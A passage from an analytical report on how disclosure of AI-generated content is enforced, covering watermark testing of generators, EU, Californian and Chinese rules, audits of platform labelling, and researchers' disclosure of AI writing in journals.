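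The model also leaves out reasons a platform might have to enforce even when AI content is popular. In the model, viewers never become suspicious of unlabelled posts or leave the platform, advertisers don't object, and regulators can't fine the platform. Each creator makes only one post, so there are no repeat offenders to penalize. Meta tightened its rules while investing heavily in AI, so some of these pressures may be strong in practice. The free correction is the sort of mild penalty the model would predict, although Meta could also have chosen it to protect people its systems wrongly flag.

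A government that wants platforms to enforce disclosure therefore can't assume they will keep doing so as AI content improves. It could set a minimum penalty, and in the third row a penalty of 0.78 would stop all hiding. But a platform that loses money on every violation it exposes might look for fewer of them. A minimum standard for detection is easier to verify, because an auditor can upload files of known origin and count how many of the AI-generated ones the platform finds.

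## Whether AI companies mark their output

An authority can also test whether AI companies mark their output by generating content with the companies' own systems. Because it knows the content is AI-generated, it needs no classifier and can't falsely accuse a photographer of using AI. This makes the companies' duty to mark output the easiest disclosure duty to check.

### Testing a generator

If a generator leaves the mark off 5% of its images, a test of 59 images has just over a 95% chance of finding at least one without it. For about the same chance of catching a generator that leaves it off 1% of images, the authority needs 299 images. If each image costs 10 cents, that test costs about $30, and the authority could test 50 generators this thoroughly for about $1,500 plus staff time. Proving one case against a user like the hotel might cost $5,000.

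If a provider doesn't mark its output, regular tests bring *p* close to 1, so the sanction only has to match what the provider saves by not marking. In the earlier example of a large provider, the EU's maximum fine was a hundred times that saving.

The authority has to test a provider's website, phone app, paid plan and API (the connection that other companies' software uses) separately, because each may mark files differently. It should use ordinary accounts, because a provider that recognised the tester could mark only the tester's files. The authority may also depend on the provider's own detector to find a watermark. A detector that labelled everything "AI-generated" would score perfectly on the provider's AI images, so the authority should also submit real photographs and other companies' AI images.

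Testing whether a mark is robust is harder, because the result depends on what the tester does to the file. Cropping an image is easy, but someone has to decide how much cropping is fair and how many marks must survive it. Without an agreed test, Meta and an authority could disagree about whether 45%, the score of Meta's detector on Reuters' cropped images, is good enough.

The EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, drafted by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), lists alterations that marks should withstand, including compression, screenshots, cropping, paraphrasing, and printing followed by scanning. Signatories must also assess how well their marks resist deliberate removal and copying. But the Code sets no pass rate. Until recognised benchmarks emerge, signatories test their systems against internal benchmarks and industry practice. Authorities can review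 the results, but a company could get good results by choosing easy tests. On 2 December 2026, the EU was still drafting common technical standards for marks, according to *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网).

The Code is much more specific about which marks a file needs. Most images, video and audio need both signed metadata and a watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text needs no mark. A provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of detection requests, but regulators, journalists and researchers never have to pay. On request, the detector must also supply a signed record of each result, with the time and a hash of the file. An authority could use that record as evidence.

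### Marks in 2025 and detectors in 2026

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) provide the best baseline in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*. They chose 50 widely used image generators from Google results, Apple's App Store and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. They made at least two images with each, one of "A PhD student" and one an obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They searched the files, the documentation and any available code for marks. The EU's marking duty didn't apply yet, so the results show what companies did without the threat of an EU fine.

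| Type of generator | Tested | Machine-readable mark | Visible label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company uses its own model | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Company uses another company's model through an API | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| Model or app on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Company uses an undisclosed model under its own brand | 15 | 3 | 4 |
| All | 50 | 19 (38%) | 9 (18%) |

Even 38% is a generous measure of compliance, because five of the 19 generators marked only some of their images and another six relied entirely on ordinary metadata, which is easy to remove. But the researchers could have missed watermarks that companies did not disclose and the public had no way to detect. Two images per generator are also too few to measure partial marking. A generator that marked half its output at random would have a 25% chance of marking both.

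Only four of the nine generators with visible labels always applied them. Two let the user decide, and three left the label off for paying customers. None of the nine reserved its label for deepfakes.

In August 2026, just after the EU and California duties began, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, and the human rights organisation WITNESS checked whether 13 companies had their own public detectors for AI-generated content. The companies were Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe, Grok, Midjourney, Mistral, HeyGen, Synthesia, ElevenLabs, Suno and TikTok. Seven apparently had none. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognised every image from the company's own generator.

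The two studies don't show whether marking increased, because a company can mark its files without offering a detector. Seven of the 13 companies already marked images in the 2025 study, and the other six weren't part of it. So at least one company that marked its images in 2025 had no apparent detector in August 2026.

A missing detector is a serious problem even if the output is marked, because a platform can't check for a watermark it can't read. When a company's detector misses an unaltered image from that company, the authority doesn't need to work out whether the mark or the detector failed, because the two are assessed together under the Code.

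Indicator concluded that the seven companies seemed to be breaking the law. This conclusion is more convincing for California than for the EU, where older generators still had a grace period.

### Signatories and enforcement

The Code's provider section had 82 signatories at the time of Indicator's test and 103 by 18 November. Many of the organisations on the European Commission's list, including Lufthansa, Lenovo and the Barcelona Provincial Council, have little to do with the main image and video generators. About half of the organisations that had signed either section by the end of July were small, recently founded companies.

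Of the 13 companies that Indicator examined, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia have signed. Adobe, ElevenLabs, HeyGen, Midjourney, Suno, TikTok's owner ByteDance and Grok's developer xAI aren't on the list of signatories. Those seven are not necessarily the companies that lacked a detector. Two companies outside Indicator's 13 are also absent from the list: Runway, a video generator, and Stability AI, whose image models many other companies use.

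Not signing the Code of Practice is weak evidence that a company doesn't mark its output. Adobe, Midjourney, Runway and xAI all marked their images in the 2025 study, and Massin lists ElevenLabs among the companies working with Google on its SynthID watermark. According to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), a company that signs must accept every commitment in the provider section. A company that dislikes one commitment may therefore stay out while following most of the others.

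As far as public reports show, neither the EU nor California had penalised a provider for missing marks by early December 2026. EU enforcement began on 2 August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), but the grace period for older generators ended only on 2 December (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The absence of fines is therefore almost no evidence of how strict the EU will be. Some countries were also still setting up their authorities. 凤凰网 reports that Poland's AI office, which opened on 28 October, was the first national AI enforcement body in the EU to be fully set up. The office can inspect companies, order them to correct violations or stop using a system, and fine them.

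California amended its law before any known case was brought under it. The amendment, SB 1000, took effect on 30 September 2026 and replaced several of the rules described earlier. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the Act now covers providers of any size whose generator is publicly accessible in the state, not only those with more than a million monthly users. Providers no longer have to offer users a visible label. They still need a free tool that checks for their hidden marks, but it can be a qualifying tool from another company. Some of the gaps Indicator found in August might therefore be legal now.

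SB 1000 also requires the hidden mark to be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible. Like the EU's robustness requirement, this is hard to enforce without an agreed test.

### China's action against ByteDance

On 28 April 2026, nearly eight months after China's labelling Measures took effect, the Cyberspace Administration of China announced that inspections had found three ByteDance products failing to label AI-generated content effectively. *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) identifies them as the video editor CapCut, the character and story app Maoxiang (also called Catbox) and the image and video generator Dreamina. According to TechNode, the failures broke the Cybersecurity Law and the rules on generative AI services as well as the labelling Measures.

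Local authorities summoned the operators, issued warnings and ordered them to fix the problems. They also penalised the people responsible, as Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) confirms. None of these accounts mentions a fine or specifies whether the missing labels were visible, machine-readable or both.

The case shows that inspectors can catch a major provider and are willing to name it publicly, but not how severe the sanction was. A warning does ByteDance little harm, but a personal penalty for a manager might change a product quickly. Chinese regulators can also impose a heavier sanction. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* describes campaigns in which they ordered app stores and social media platforms to remove unlabelled AI services. A small app could lose nearly all its customers if it were removed.

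### What companies gain from leaving marks off

Providers have more reason to avoid visible labels than hidden marks because customers can see the labels. Among the ten companies in the 2025 study that used their own models, eight added a machine-readable mark but only two added a visible label. Rijsbosch and colleagues attribute the shortage of visible labels to their effect on users, since adding one is neither expensive nor technically difficult.

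Hidden marks can benefit the provider. Many of the companies that added them also run a search engine or a media platform, and the marks help them keep AI images from flooding it. They also help these companies keep AI output out of their training data, where it can make later models worse. A company that only sells an image app has neither of these reasons to add marks.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that experts reject the claim that a watermark makes generated text worse, a worry that providers of text generators might have.

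Some companies charge for output without a visible watermark. Dreamina, for example, watermarks free users' output but not subscribers'. If a generator had a million users and 2% of them paid $10 a month to avoid the watermark, it would earn $2.4 million a year from them. The watermark also advertises the product whenever a free user posts an image.

Selling output without a visible watermark isn't necessarily a violation. China allows it on the conditions described earlier, as long as the hidden metadata stays in the file. Dramart, another ByteDance service, offers customers a watermark-free option and explains the rules. In the EU, the Code only encourages providers to offer a visible label. But the practice weakens disclosure, since buyers probably include those with the most to gain from hiding AI use.

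The Code forbids signatories to offer or promote tools meant to get around hidden marks. In China, users have found that some AI companies' watermark-removal services can erase the companies' own visible marks. Other users have obtained unmarked images by downloading them in a different way. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* leaves open whether the companies intended this.

ByteDance adds visible labels to much of its output in China, but Seedance 2.0 does not add them by default abroad. This is probably because of legal requirements and customer preferences rather than a technical obstacle.

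### Small and foreign providers

Enforcement is harder against smaller companies. In the 2025 study, only 3 of the 40 generators that didn't run on Hugging Face came from a provider in an EU country. The others came from countries including China, Turkey, Vietnam, Pakistan and Bahrain. The AI Act applies to these providers if people in the EU use their products, and an authority can test their generators as cheaply as Google's. But it may struggle to collect a fine from a small company with no office or assets in Europe.

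App stores could help enforce marking, because many of these companies depend on them. China requires a store to ask whether an app generates content with AI, and to check its labelling documents, before offering it. Regulators can reach a store much more easily than a developer abroad, and removing an app doesn't depend on collecting a fine.

The companies that supply the models could help too. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that most generators that named an outside model used one from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs. If these companies added a robust watermark by default, developers of small apps would have to remove it on purpose instead of remembering to add one. At the moment, marks are often lost between the model and the app. The researchers found a watermark from open-source software used with these models in six generators whose providers hadn't disclosed it, but many other generators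 with the same models had none.

The AI Act doesn't require model suppliers to mark output, because Article 50 covers complete AI systems, not the models inside them. The Code encourages suppliers to build watermarks into their models but doesn't require it. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest treating a ready-to-use API as a system, so that the supplier would have to mark its output. That would cover models that customers reach online but not models that people download.

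### Open-weight models

Open-weight systems aren't exempt from the EU's marking duty. An authority can download one, generate images with its standard software and check them for a mark. But this tests only the version the developer published, not copies people run with the watermark switched off.

The Code allows for this limit. Most signatories must forbid users to remove metadata marks, but those with open-source systems only have to say in the documentation that users shouldn't. Building the watermark into the model would make it harder to remove, because users could no longer just switch off a separate piece of software. Skilled users could still retrain the model or choose an older one.

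California now has a procedure for modified systems. If a provider knows that an identifiable licensee has changed the provider's system so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee. A notified licensee has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and must report what it did. If the licensee doesn't, the provider must tell the state's attorney general. This could work against a company that sells a modified generator, but it won't work against an anonymous person with a downloaded model. Providers also don't have to look for violations.

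### Whether the main providers are enough

The case for concentrating on the main providers is that most people use whatever tool is convenient. A hotel employee who wants a clip of a pool has no particular interest in avoiding a watermark. If the large companies mark everything, platforms can label most AI content automatically, including posts from people who have never heard of the rules. Authorities could keep those companies compliant for very little money and spend the rest of their budget elsewhere.

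However, people who want to deceive will move to tools that don't add marks, so a high overall marking rate can coexist with a low one among deceptive posts. As a hypothetical example, suppose a platform carries 1,000 AI posts, of which 20 are meant to deceive. Suppose also that the main providers' tools mark everything they make, and that they made 95% of the ordinary posts but only a quarter of the deceptive ones. Marks would then cover 936 posts (94%), but only 5 of the 20 deceptive ones, which matter most.

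Each argument is right about a different group of people. Marks from the main providers are worth having for ordinary content even if they never catch a fraudster. How many deceivers switch to running their own models depends on how easy that is. Someone who would gain $25 from a fake post may not bother to set up a model at home, while someone planning a $100,000 fraud will. Most of the effort is in the initial setup, so it soon becomes worthwhile for someone who posts fakes every day.

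In 2025, though, people could make unmarked content without setting anything up. Twelve of the 15 generators that used undisclosed models under their own brands put no detectable mark on their output, and anyone could use them through a website or a phone app. Authorities can test these apps for a few dollars each and press app stores to drop the ones that fail. People without technical skills who want to deceive others would then have fewer tools that produce unmarked content.

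## How much AI content gets labelled on social media

Even if every generator marked its output, platforms would still have to read the mark and show viewers a label. Outsiders can test whether platforms do this, much as an authority tests a generator. They upload files they know are AI-generated, without declaring them as such, and count how many get labelled.

### Tests with known files

Indicator published the first audit of how much AI content social media platforms label in October 2025. Over three weeks it put 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest labelled the largest share of images, at 55%. TikTok labelled content from its own in-app tool but no other AI videos. Google and Meta regularly missed content from their own generators, which should have been the easiest for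 them to recognise.

In March 2026 Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. Whether a file got a label depended on the generator, the platform and the device used for the upload. Some failures began with the generator. For example, Meta didn't seem to attach Content Credentials to images and videos from meta.ai, so platforms that checked for them would have found none.

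Rijsbosch and colleagues used a wider range of generators. On 21 September 2026, they asked ten popular tools, including Gemini, Grok, Kling AI and Adobe's, for a hyperrealistic image and video of a person walking down the street. Some tools could make only one of the two, so there were 17 files. The researchers checked each file for marks, posted it with standard settings from an empty account, and looked for an automatic label 24 hours later. The platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%.

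The last column of the table counts only files whose Content Credentials a free public checker could verify.

| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | September files with verifiable Content Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | – | – |
| Pinterest | 67% | – | – |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 (63%) | 3 of 5 |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) | 7 of 11 |
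| Instagram | 15 of 105 (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) | 11 of 11 |
| X | – | 7 of 17 (41%) | 7 of 11 |

Instagram's improvement is probably real. In September it labelled all five files from Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies whose tools Indicator had used. At March's rate, that would almost never happen by chance. But the samples are so small that a single file changes Instagram's September score by 6 percentage points and YouTube's by more than 12. All the uploads also came from one account within a short time, so another tester with a different device might have got different results.

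### Marks that platforms don't act on

Of the 23 uploads that got no label in September, 18 had a machine-readable mark. The other five were from Luma, a generator whose files carried only a visible watermark. Instagram and YouTube each labelled one Luma file anyway, so they probably used evidence besides metadata.

Ten of the 18 files had verifiable Content Credentials. TikTok and YouTube say they read this kind of metadata, yet TikTok left four of these files unlabelled and YouTube two. TikTok missed both of OpenAI's files, which Instagram and X labelled. Platforms could have caught all ten by reading the metadata, without a better classifier.

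The platforms may not have looked for the marks, or they may have found them and not shown a label. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe and helped develop C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the metadata but sometimes use it only internally. A platform might also distrust the company that signed the metadata.

The remaining eight misses involved ordinary metadata. Six were Kling AI files, and platforms labelled only one of Kling's seven uploads. The format alone doesn't explain this, because the generator HappyHorse puts the same kind of AI field in its metadata, and platforms labelled three of its four uploads.

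Platforms also remove marks. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts, most of the original metadata and Content Credentials were gone. The marks that Google's and OpenAI's own checkers detect generally survived. Only TikTok consistently added its own mark to downloaded files, in both the metadata and the Content Credentials. YouTube did so for some files, and Instagram and X mostly didn't.

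Suppose Instagram reads the metadata in a hotel's pool clip and labels the clip as AI-generated. If a travel account downloads the clip and posts it on YouTube, YouTube may find no metadata. California's ban on knowingly stripping provenance data, which starts in January 2027, could prevent some of this metadata loss.

### Deepfakes already in circulation

Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 posts by other people from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in late August 2026. They used 15 keywords linked to public risks, such as "war", "storm" and "migrants", and five linked to AI, such as "deepfake". Three researchers then used the Commission's definition of a deepfake to classify a random sample of 500 posts, divided equally among the platforms.

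Of the 75 deepfakes found, 43 were among the 400 posts from the risk keywords. Only 14 of those 43 (33%) carried one of the platform's AI labels.

The 33% measures how often viewers of risky topics see a label on a deepfake, whoever added it, while the 61% in the upload test measures how well platforms recognise easy files. The test uploads were untouched files, nearly all with marks, and only the platform could have labelled them. The 43 deepfakes could have come from generators that add no marks, or lost their marks through editing or an earlier upload, and their creators could have added the labels.

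With only 43 posts, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 20% to 47% for the labelling rate. Some posts may also have been misclassified. Two researchers independently judged each post in most of the sample. They agreed 84% of the time on whether a post was a deepfake (a Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement) and settled disagreements by discussion. If five of the 29 unlabelled posts weren't really deepfakes, the labelling rate would be 37%.

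The researchers counted a post as generated or manipulated only when they saw clear signs, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts in which they found no clear signs had an AI label. The labelling rate among all deepfakes could therefore be higher or lower than 33%.

Labels were much more common on posts found using the AI keywords. People who tag a video "madewithai" usually have little interest in hiding how they made it, so samples based on AI hashtags overstate compliance. Some labels are also hard to see. In the full collection, 40% of the AI labels on Instagram and 18% of those on YouTube appeared only in the post's description, which takes a click or two to open.

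### Who applies the labels

Platforms now apply more of the labels themselves. Creators had added 42% of the AI labels in the Instagram collection and 37% of those in the TikTok collection. The data didn't show who had applied the labels on X or YouTube. When AI Forensics studied automated AI accounts on TikTok in 2025, creators had labelled 30% of the posts and TikTok had labelled about 1%. Those accounts were unusual, so the change may be smaller than it appears.

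The split gives a rough estimate of how often platforms catch undeclared deepfakes. If creators added about 40% of the 14 labels, or six, then platforms labelled eight of the other 37 deepfakes, or 22%. If detection also led to a penalty, as it now can on Instagram and Facebook after Meta's policy change in December, a 22% chance of detection would lower the hotel's minimum sanction from $833 to about $230.

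The same estimate helps separate the two causes of missing labels. In the upload test, platforms labelled 34 of the 52 uploads with machine-readable marks, or 65%. If they label marked deepfakes in circulation at the same rate and never label unmarked ones, a 22% labelling rate implies that about a third of the undeclared deepfakes arrived with a mark. Labelling every marked deepfake would then raise the rate only to about 33%.

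This calculation, which doesn't come from Rijsbosch and colleagues, could be wrong in either direction. Some of the posts date from before platforms handled marks as well as they do now, so more than a third may have had marks. Platforms may also have detected some deepfakes that had no marks, in which case fewer than a third had them. Still, the calculation suggests that most unlabelled deepfakes would stay unlabelled even if platforms read every mark, although unread marks caused most of the failures in the upload test.

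Unread marks are an easier problem to fix than missing ones. An auditor can upload a few hundred marked files, tell the platform which ones it missed, and repeat the test a month later. Acting on a genuine mark also carries little risk of accusing a human creator. For deepfakes without marks, platforms need classifiers, tips and human reviewers, which are expensive and lead to some wrongful flags. Better detection may already be helping on YouTube, where the share of posts with AI labels rose sharply among uploads from the third quarter of 2026, after the company introduced its internal detection system in May. More AI uploads or more honest creators could also explain part of the rise.

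### What platforms report to the EU

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain their moderation decisions to affected users and submit those explanations to a public database. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) examined the 153 million explanations tagged "synthetic media" between September 2023 and April 2026.

| Reported measure | Explanations | Share |
|---|---|---|
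| Removal | 129.8 million | 85% |
| Demotion | 19.1 million | 12% |
| Label | 1.4 million | 0.9% |

Platforms reported about 105 removals or demotions for every label. If these figures covered everything platforms do, labelling would be a small part of how they handle AI content.

Most AI labels almost certainly never enter the database under this tag. Indicator estimates that platforms have applied billions of them, and even among Instagram posts found through risk keywords, 19% had one. Facebook and Instagram submitted 98% of the explanations, so the figures also show little about other companies. Sekwenz cautions that the tag doesn't prove a platform acted because the content was synthetic. Meta might have removed an AI-generated advertisement because it was a scam. Platforms can also submit several explanations for one item.

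The database shows that Meta restricts a great deal of content it classifies as synthetic, nearly always without outside prompting. Platforms attributed 98% of the decisions to their own initiative, and tips from users accounted for very few.

Removal doesn't seem to make up for missing labels on deepfakes that reach a large audience. When Rijsbosch and colleagues checked their 75 deepfakes again two to four weeks later, only four were gone, and two of those had been labelled. Their sample excluded anything platforms had removed before late August, so it doesn't measure how many deepfakes platforms stop early.

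### China's campaigns

China has enforced a broad labelling duty on platforms and users for longer than any other country in this comparison. After the first four months, platforms including Douyin, Bilibili and Weibo had put prominent notices on more than 220 million pieces of AI content, according to Yu Yonghe, who heads a technology bureau at the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). His article is translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*.

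Yu's article says the rules rely on metadata instead of requiring watermarks, to keep costs down for smaller platforms. Platforms must label suspected AI content when they identify traces of generation, but Yu says the rules don't oblige them to run detection. Somebody who takes a screenshot and declares nothing can therefore avoid both the metadata check and the self-declaration check. Many of the 220 million notices probably went on content whose makers hadn't tried to hide its origin.

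The Cyberspace Administration of China runs periodic campaigns against some of the AI content that goes unlabelled. In February 2026 it announced penalties for 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items in a campaign against such content, including invented incidents and impersonations of public figures, according to TechNode.

Later campaigns combined AI labels with other rules. MLex's *China's platforms purge 37,000 noncompliant clips in content labeling crackdown* (2026) covers a month in which six platforms also looked for unlabelled drama and staged marketing. By 12 May, the CAC had counted more than 520,000 short-video removals since January, according to Yicai Global (2026). In July the CAC published figures for the following two months, which appear in Xinhua's *中央网信办从严处置一批短视频内容标注不规范的账号和平台* (2026). The cases it described were all staged or invented stories, such as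 people posing as couriers who had to take their children to work, and it did not describe any of them as AI-generated.

A separate campaign against AI misuse began in April. Legal Daily's *整治AI应用乱象 专项行动已处置账号2.6万余个* (2026) gives the results of the campaign's first phase, which covered unregistered models and poisoned training data as well as missing labels. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) gives later figures, apparently for the second phase, which also targeted violent and vulgar content.

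| Period in 2026 | Main target | Items removed | Accounts penalised | Labels added or corrected | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February campaign | Unlabelled AI content | 543,000 | 13,421 | – | TechNode |
| Month to 21 March | Unlabelled AI, fictional and staged videos | 37,000 | 3,400 | 600,000 | MLex |
| January to 12 May | Misleading or unlabelled short videos | 520,000 | 68,000 | – | Yicai Global |
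| Two months to 10 July | Unlabelled or mislabelled short videos | 241,000 | 21,000 | 1,275,000 | Xinhua |
| April to 6 July | AI misuse, first phase | 6,000,000 | 26,000 | – | Legal Daily |
| To 2 September | AI misuse, apparently second phase | 5,610,000 | 49,000 | – | Xinhua |

These rows overlap and count different offences, so adding them up would be misleading. The total of 98,000 accounts that the CAC announced in early May also combines different offences. Some of those accounts had posted unlabelled AI videos of dogs cooking, but Li (2026) reports in *Chinese 'self-media' accounts penalized for misleading publishing* that others had failed to name their news sources or to mark staged scenes as fiction.

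The two rows with label counts suggest that platforms usually label an unlabelled short video rather than remove it. In the month to 21 March, they added about 16 labels for every video they removed. In the two months to 10 July, they added or corrected about five labels for every removal.

Unlabelled AI content remained easy to find. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* cites a researcher who found many unlabelled AI videos on Rednote in February, after the CAC first pressed platforms to act. The author's search in June, described earlier, had the same result. Neither observation measures the share of AI content that goes unlabelled, and there seems to be no public Chinese audit like the European ones, which used known files and counted missed labels.

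### Why removals don't give a detection rate

*Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* compares a campaign that cleared 960,000 items in two months with the more than 130 million videos uploaded to the Chinese internet every day. The campaign cleared about 16,000 items a day, equivalent to about 0.012% of daily video uploads.

Calculating *p*, the chance of catching undisclosed AI content, requires the number of undisclosed AI videos, which nobody has measured. The 0.012% figure can't be used as *p* because it is a share of all 130 million videos, most of which aren't AI-generated, and some of the AI-generated ones already carry a label. If 1% of uploads were undisclosed AI videos, 16,000 would be 1.2% of them. If only 0.1% were, it would be 12%. The hotel's assumed 6% lies between these figures, but so do many other plausible values.

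The numerator is unreliable too. Jiang (2025) shows in *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products* that the 960,000 items come from a campaign between April and June 2025, before the current labelling rules took effect. The campaign covered the misuse of AI in general, and the items weren't necessarily videos or posted during the campaign. The total may also leave out much of what platforms handle on their own. From January to April 2026, Rednote alone handled more than a million cases of AI-related misconduct, including over 800,000 AI-run accounts and nearly 150,000 fake AI-generated posts.

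A regulator could estimate *p* by uploading unlabelled AI videos from ordinary accounts and recording how many the platforms find and penalise. It could run the same test before, during and after a campaign.

### Whether campaigns deter

*Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* argues that recurring campaigns discourage evasion by reminding people that the regulator is watching. This is plausible, but the published totals can't confirm it. Platforms added about 600,000 labels in the month to 21 March and an average of about 640,000 a month in the two months to 10 July. If the campaigns deter evasion, platforms should eventually have fewer labels to add. But the second campaign covered more platforms, so the share of videos that needed correcting could have fallen while the number stayed about the same.

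Research on other kinds of enforcement gives some support for a lasting effect. The Danish tax audits and Canadian site inspections described earlier both influenced later behaviour, but these effects were on the people audited and the sites inspected. Most creators in China only hear about a campaign, and someone whose unlabelled videos stay up through several campaigns might conclude that the risk is low.

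Enforcement campaigns can also deter more when their dates are unpredictable. Suppose the hotel's chance of being caught is 6% in ordinary months and 30% during a two-month campaign each year, and the sanction is $500. The expected loss per clip is $30 in an ordinary month and $150 during the campaign. If the hotel gains $50 per clip by hiding its AI use and knows the campaign dates, it will label its clips for those two months and hide its AI use for the other ten. If it can't tell when a campaign is under way, its average chance of being caught is 10% and its expected loss is $50, which is just enough to make it label all year.

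China announces many of its campaigns. In May 2026 the CAC said that platforms must crack down on unlabelled short videos before December, according to MLex (2026). A creator could wait until a campaign ends before posting, but the CAC has made this less effective by telling platforms to review existing videos as well as new ones. If the hotel posts a clip in an ordinary month and leaves it online, the next campaign gives the platform a second chance to find it. This raises the total chance of detection to 34% and the expected loss to $171. The hotel could delete the clip before the campaign, but it would then lose any later bookings the clip might bring.

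The tax experiment described earlier supports the same conclusion, since audits of past returns worked better than audits of future ones. A campaign that searches old posts should therefore be a better deterrent than one that only checks new uploads, even if everyone knows when the search will start.

The May order also required creators to choose a label before publishing a short video. The CAC had tested the new labels with 12 major companies and gave all platforms until the end of May to add them. The requirement could raise compliance between campaigns as well, because creators who would otherwise forget the label now have to choose one, though they can still deliberately choose the wrong one.

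## Whether researchers disclose AI use

Researchers publish under their own names and depend on their reputations, so getting caught should harm them more than it harms social media users, who can open a new account if a platform bans them. But editors have few marks to check in a manuscript and mostly rely on text classifiers or on what authors admit. Scientific publishing therefore shows how people respond to a disclosure rule when *S* can be large but *p* is usually low.

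### Journals with and without a policy

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined 5,114 leading journals and 5.2 million papers from January 2021 to June 2025. About 70% of the journals had an AI policy, and nearly all of these let authors use AI if they disclosed it. AI writing grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without one, and chance could easily explain the small difference.

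A rule that permits AI use isn't meant to reduce it, so the number of disclosures is a better test of these policies than the amount of AI use. He and Bu searched 75,172 full texts published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed AI help with the writing, or about 0.1%. Two-thirds of the 76 appeared in journals with a policy, which is close to those journals' share of all the texts searched. But He and Bu didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy, so some of the papers may predate their journal's policy.

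Two of the journals allowed AI without requiring disclosure. One of them, the *Journal of Educational Evaluation for Health Professions*, explains that its editors can't screen for AI use consistently.

### Estimating AI use in a group of papers

He and Bu estimated AI writing by applying a method from Liang, Potts and colleagues (2025) to the adjectives in abstracts. The method compares how often words appear in human-written text and in text from a language model, then finds the mixture of the two that best fits a new group of papers.

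Suppose "pivotal" appears in 1% of human abstracts and 11% of AI-written ones. If it appears in 3% of this year's abstracts, the best estimate is that 20% of them are AI-written, because 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 11% = 3%. The full method uses all the adjectives at once and finds the share that makes the observed counts most likely.

The estimate doesn't show which abstracts are AI-written. Of the 1,000 abstracts in this example, 30 contain "pivotal", and 8 of those are human-written. An editor who accused all 30 authors would be wrong more than a quarter of the time and would miss 178 of the 200 AI-written abstracts. Using many words to judge a single paper would be more accurate, but that is what classifiers do, and they also make errors. The method also can't distinguish an author who had AI polish the grammar from one who had it write the text, and it can count formulaic technical prose as AI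 writing.

In the first quarter of 2025, He and Bu's estimate of AI content was about 40 times the disclosure rate of 0.43%. They conclude that for every 40 papers with statistical signs of AI use, only one disclosed it. Disclosure lagged far behind use, but some researchers counted as not disclosing may not have broken a rule, because some journals had no rule and others let authors declare AI use in a cover letter or submission form that readers never see.

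The ratio also combines different samples. The estimate of AI content comes from abstracts, while the disclosure rate comes from the full texts that He and Bu could download. Two-thirds of those texts are from journals that are mostly or entirely open access. Only 4,513 of the texts date from 2025, so a rate of 0.43% represents at most about 20 disclosures.

Cokyasar (2026), in *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, drew a random sample of engineering articles that included subscription journals. Of the articles from 2025, 3.7% disclosed AI help with the writing. If AI content in engineering was about 17%, the level He and Bu's ratio implies across all fields, the gap between AI use and disclosure would be less than five to one. AI content in engineering was probably higher than 17% by the end of 2025, so the true gap may be wider, but 40 to 1 looks like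 an overestimate.

### Asking authors directly

Disclosure rates in Cokyasar's sample varied widely by publisher. Elsevier, which asks authors to put a separate AI declaration in the manuscript, published 79 of the 98 articles with a statement. Its disclosure rate in 2025 was 7.0%, compared with 1.3% for all other publishers. Elsevier's authors may differ from other authors, but Cokyasar thinks the figures largely reflect which journals ask for a declaration.

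Medical journals require authors to answer a question about AI use when they submit a manuscript. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* (Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues) found that authors declared AI use in 2.7% of 82,829 manuscripts at 13 JAMA Network journals. The monthly rate rose from 1.6% in September 2023 to 4.2% in May 2025. *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, 2026) found a rate of 5.7% among 25,114 manuscripts.

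Readers of *JAMA Network Open*, one of the JAMA journals, probably saw far fewer disclosures of AI use than its editors did. Authors declared AI use in 4.1% of the manuscripts they submitted to the journal. But when Wolfrath and colleagues searched the acknowledgements of 7,251 articles it published between January 2022 and March 2025, they found only 15 disclosures, or 0.2%. The journal began asking about AI use in September 2023, and even if all 15 disclosures appeared after that, the rate for that period would be only about 0.4%. The two counts aren't fully comparable, because Wolfrath and colleagues left out uses such as data analysis, and most submissions never become articles.

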